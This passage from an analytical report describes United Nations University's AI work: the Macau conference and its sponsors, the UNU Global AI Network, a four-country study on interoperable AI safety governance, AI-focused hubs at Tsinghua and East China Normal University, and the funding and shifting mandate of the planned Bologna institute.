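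United Nations University's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2026* lists the third annual conference for 25 and 26 November 2026, again in Macau. It seems to have gone ahead as planned, since United Nations University's *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs* reports the results of the youth competition scheduled for the second day. Members of the network may offer to host the conference, but so far it has only been held in Macau.

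Local businesses help support the UNU Macau AI Conference. Galaxy Entertainment Group, a casino operator, presented a session on AI and young people in 2025, according to Macau Post Daily's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants*. In 2026, MGM, another casino operator, was the partner and provided the venue, and Macau's education bureau and the Asia-Europe Foundation also gave support. UNU Macau also advertised for sponsors. The institute's programme budget for 2026–2027 has no separate line for the conference, so the conference presumably relies on such partners for much of its cost.

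The conference's subject has also changed. In 2024, when UNU presented the conference as its contribution to the Summit of the Future, AI governance was one of three tracks. The 2026 conference was mainly about education in schools and universities, though its programme also included algorithmic accountability and international cooperation on AI. This focus suits the local partners and UNU's teaching role, but it is further from the UN's negotiations on AI.

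### The UNU Global AI Network

The UNU Global AI Network brings together universities, companies, governments, international organisations and civil society groups that work on AI for sustainable development. It began with more than 40 members from over 19 countries and regions, according to the United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network Officially Launched*. It had grown to 124 members in 36 countries, according to UNU Macau's annual report for 2025.

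In its brochure for the network, United Nations University (2026) counts 129 members in 37 countries, 71 per cent of them from the Global South. Growth has therefore slowed, perhaps partly because UNU charges a fee to members who join from 2026 onwards, although the two counts are only months apart.

Applicants submit a form, sign a pledge, go through an internal review and then pay a fee. In the pledge, they promise to follow UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in their AI work, according to United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network*. The fee depends on the type of member, and UNU gives the amounts only on request. Members can also buy sponsorship packages.

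UNU describes the network as a way to put the Global Digital Compact into practice. The network started in April 2024, but member states adopted the Compact only in September, so this purpose must have developed over time. A first draft of the Compact existed in April, and the organisers of the Macau conference had read it.

The network operates under UNU's "strategic leadership", but the Macau institute does most of the visible work. It hosts the network's pages on its website, publishes the membership figures in its annual report, and holds the conference where members meet. None of the eight advisory board members has a listed post at UNU. The co-chairs are Weidong Ji of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Vivian Ogochukwu Nwaocha of the National Open University of Nigeria. The scientific adviser is Marc Deisenroth, who holds a machine learning professorship named after Google DeepMind.

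So far the network has been most productive in organising events. Its youth competition for AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals attracted 131 proposals from 47 countries in 2025 and more than 300 from over 70 countries and regions in 2026. Members can also propose discussions for a dialogue series, and volumes for the UNU Book Series on Artificial Intelligence and Sustainable Development, which UNU launched with the publisher Springer at the 2025 conference.

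UNU Macau and the network probably organise the UNU Rector AI Lecture Series, although it bears the Rector's title. The network's brochure lists the lectures among its activities, and UNU Macau reported on the second one in April 2026. The fourth was on the programme of the November conference, according to United Nations University's *AI Conference Day*.

### A study of AI safety rules in four countries

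The network's most substantial joint research is a policy report, *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance: Ethics, Regulations, and Standards*. Interoperability here means that different countries' ethical principles, laws and technical standards can work together without being identical. For example, if two countries accepted the same safety tests for self-driving cars, a manufacturer could test a car once and sell it in both, even if their laws on who pays after a crash differed.

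Scholars and practitioners from China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom conducted the study, comparing how the four countries govern AI in education, self-driving cars and cross-border data transfers. The team worked online under UNU Macau's guidance, according to United Nations University's *Advancing Safe, Interoperable, and Human-Centered AI Governance*, a profile of one participant, Yik Chan Chin.

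Chin believes mistakes in these sectors can damage people's rights and safety as well as public trust. She lists risks including biased algorithms, leaks of private data, deepfakes, cyberattacks and unreliable automated decisions. In her view, regulators have to deal with these risks throughout the life of an AI system, and the public will trust such systems only if safeguards are consistent.

The study's main conclusion is that countries can make their rules more compatible by learning from one another, while keeping rules that suit local conditions. In what Chin calls "regulatory learning", a government examines the results of its own experiments, looks at what other countries have tried and exchanges lessons with other regions. The study recommends that countries start with shared problems and then develop policies for them together.

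This approach is practical because it does not require a treaty. It works best where governments share a goal and differ mainly in how they pursue it, as they may with car safety. It is less useful where they disagree about the goal, for instance about whether certain data should leave the country.

The choice of countries also limits the study. It leaves out the United States and the European Union, whose companies and regulators strongly influence AI elsewhere. It includes no African or Latin American country either, although the network wants to bring the Global South into discussions of AI. Still, the project has Chinese and British researchers comparing safety rules, which is an example of the "bridge" between East and West that UNU Macau says it wants to be.

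It also shows how the conference and the network can help a small institute. Chin joined the network after attending the 2024 conference, and the study drew on researchers in four countries, a breadth UNU Macau could hardly have achieved alone.

### UNU Hubs and the Chinese universities

UNU also works with outside researchers through UNU Hubs, which are units inside existing universities that agree to work closely with a UNU institute on research, education and training. According to UNU's budget document, the institute can draw on the host university's experts and resources, while the university gets better access to the UN and policymakers. UNU can therefore start work in a new subject or country without paying for a whole institute.

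The first hubs were mostly about the environment. In its 2025 annual report, UNU listed hubs in Calgary, New York, Lund, Hong Kong, Paris, Dresden, Hamburg and Pretoria, on subjects such as water, climate engineering and the education of young people. None had AI as its stated subject. The Hong Kong hub, on humanitarian innovation and technology, was the first in Asia. UNU Macau set it up with Lingnan University, according to United Nations University's *UNU Macau Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

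In April 2026 UNU Macau announced two hubs on AI, which were among the first UNU Hubs in mainland China. The hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing works on ethical and responsible AI development, and the one at East China Normal University in Shanghai works on AI in finance.

UNU set up the Tsinghua hub through UNU Macau, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance hosts it. Rector Tshilidzi Marwala signed the agreement for UNU and Bin Yang signed for Tsinghua, according to AI Spectrum India's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub*. Marwala's signature shows that he was willing to commit UNU to a partnership on AI governance through the Macau institute. It does not prove that he had a special interest in Macau, since the head of a university would normally sign such an agreement.

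Macau's location makes the institute the obvious part of UNU to work with Chinese universities, much as a New York location helps with the UN Secretariat. The institute is also considering a double master's degree with Tsinghua. Outside Macau, UNU has announced an AI hub at SOAS University of London, with an institute for environmental economics and development as the third partner.

### The institute in Bologna

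UNU's most ambitious plan for AI is the institute in Bologna. International experts studied the idea in 2022 and found it feasible. In June 2023 the Council authorised the Rector to negotiate. United Nations University's *New UNU Institute in Italy Will Drive Global Collaboration in Big Data* gave the second half of 2024 as the earliest possible opening.

The negotiations took much longer. On 4 December 2025, UNU's budget document for the Council still described the talks with Italy as "at an advanced stage". The two sides signed the agreements eight days later. According to United Nations University's *UNU Signs Agreements to Establish New Institute Focused on Big Data* (2025), UNU hoped to open the institute in the second half of 2026, provided the Italian parliament ratified the agreements. By early December 2026 there was no sign that parliament had ratified them or that the institute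 had opened.

#### What Italy has promised

Italy pledged $40 million in 2023 for the UNU Endowment Fund. It will pay the money only after parliamentary ratification, according to L'Indipendente's *L'ONU apre a Bologna l'università per studiare intelligenza artificiale* (2023). The Italian government and the region of Emilia-Romagna also promised a combined €2.5 million a year for the Bologna institute's first ten years. Italy financed a new building in Bologna's Technopole, a research park, and the region planned to invest a further €5 million between 2023 and 2025, according to OnuItalia's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

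UNU did not repeat the figures when it announced the signing. If they still hold, one can compare them with Macau's. At UNU's current withdrawal rate of 4.5 per cent, the endowment would eventually yield

$40 million × 0.045 = $1.8 million a year.

With the €2.5 million, the Bologna institute would have over $4 million a year. UNU Macau's budget for 2026–2027 is about $2.9 million a year, although this counts only confirmed funding. After ten years, without a new grant, Bologna would have $1.8 million a year from its endowment, less than the almost $2.2 million Macau now receives from its own.

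#### A changing mandate

In 2023 UNU wanted the institute to use AI and big data to manage "human habitat change", with climate change, disasters and conflict as likely subjects. As described, it would overlap with UNU's environment institute in Bonn at least as much as with the Macau institute. UNU kept these subjects when it signed the agreements in December 2025, but Marwala said the work would also extend to other fields.

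Other descriptions make its work sound more like that of the Macau institute. UNU's latest annual report calls it the UNU Institute for Artificial Intelligence and "a dedicated research engine for responsible AI governance". In February 2026 Marwala described a more technical institute, whose researchers would experiment with AI systems and work on their source code. In UNU's *From Bologna To Africa, What Ant Colonies Can Teach Us*, he argued that people who govern AI need this practical knowledge. He wants the institute to develop AI with universities in Africa and other parts of the Global South, including systems that need little data and computing power.

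Marwala also called the Bologna institute the first in the UN system to work directly with AI algorithms. That is hard to reconcile with the record of the Macau institute, which began as a software institute and has built an AI simulator for policymakers in the Arab region. He may mean that Bologna will develop the underlying methods, while Macau mostly applies them. The two would still have much in common, including an interest in AI governance and the Global South.

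UNU has not explained how they would divide the work. Neither its 2023 announcement nor the one in December 2025 mentions Macau. Both governments and UNU did say in 2023 that the institute would cooperate with other parts of the university, and Marwala repeated this in February. The omission of Macau could mean that UNU has not yet settled the details.

#### Why Bologna

A fairly simple explanation for the location is that the UNU Council is cautious about new institutes without a large endowment. After UNU's early decades, hosts tended to offer money for running costs instead of capital, and only for a limited time. The Council adopted criteria for new institutes in June 2018 and revised them in May 2019.

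Italy's offer of $40 million meets the Council's condition, and UNU would not have received it for an institute elsewhere. Under such a policy, new work tends to go where a government will pay for it, even if an existing institute already has expertise in the subject.

Bologna also offered the Technopole, whose Leonardo supercomputer and weather centre would be useful for research on climate and disasters. In their 2023 statement, UNU and its Italian partners cited the region's researchers, supercomputers and cloud infrastructure as reasons for choosing the city. It also mattered to Marwala that Bologna has the world's oldest university, according to ANSA's *Expo* (2025).

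Funding and computing resources explain the institute's location better than its focus on AI. UNU could have asked Italy to support an institute with a narrower environmental mandate, or given Macau a formal role in this one. It apparently did neither, which suggests, though it does not establish, that UNU did not regard AI as a subject that belonged to Macau. The plan did not begin as a judgment on Macau by the present Rector, Marwala, since the feasibility study dates from 2022, before he took office.

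The planned institute in Kőszeg, Hungary, went through a similar process. According to iASK, a research institute in the town, a panel appointed by Marwala studied the proposal, and on 3 June 2025 the Council authorised him to take it further. UNU signed an agreement with Hungary that November. The institute will use methods for thinking about the future to study peace, security and transformative technologies, so its work may include AI.

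### AI as a subject for the whole university

UNU's strategic plan for 2025–2029 has four research themes: peace and security, the environment (including climate and energy), economic and social development, and transformative technologies. Most of the Macau institute's projects belong to the fourth theme, but the plan makes it a priority for the whole university, so all the institutes have a reason to work on such technologies. UNU also intends to remain a federation of institutes and to strengthen cooperation through thematic networks. The UNU Global AI Network fits this plan well because it lets the Macau institute bring people together without controlling what other institutes do.

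Several institutes already treat AI as part of their subjects. In 2025 the regional cooperation institute in Bruges held a workshop on AI governance in Europe and elsewhere. The sustainability institute in Tokyo held a seminar on AI in higher education, and UNU-EGOV organised a session on AI in cities. In 2026 researchers at the institute for water, environment and health proposed using AI to help electrical grids cope with a changing climate, with limits on the AI's own energy use (United Nations University, *Electrical Grids Planned on Outdated Climate Data Face Physical and Fiscal Risk*).

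These projects need knowledge of water, cities or regional politics as well as AI, so moving them all to Macau would make little sense. UNU's headquarters also holds its own AI events. UNU has announced an AI summit in Tokyo for 12 December 2026, less than three weeks after the Macau conference, co-hosted with the Asian Productivity Organization and the Asian Development Bank Institute.
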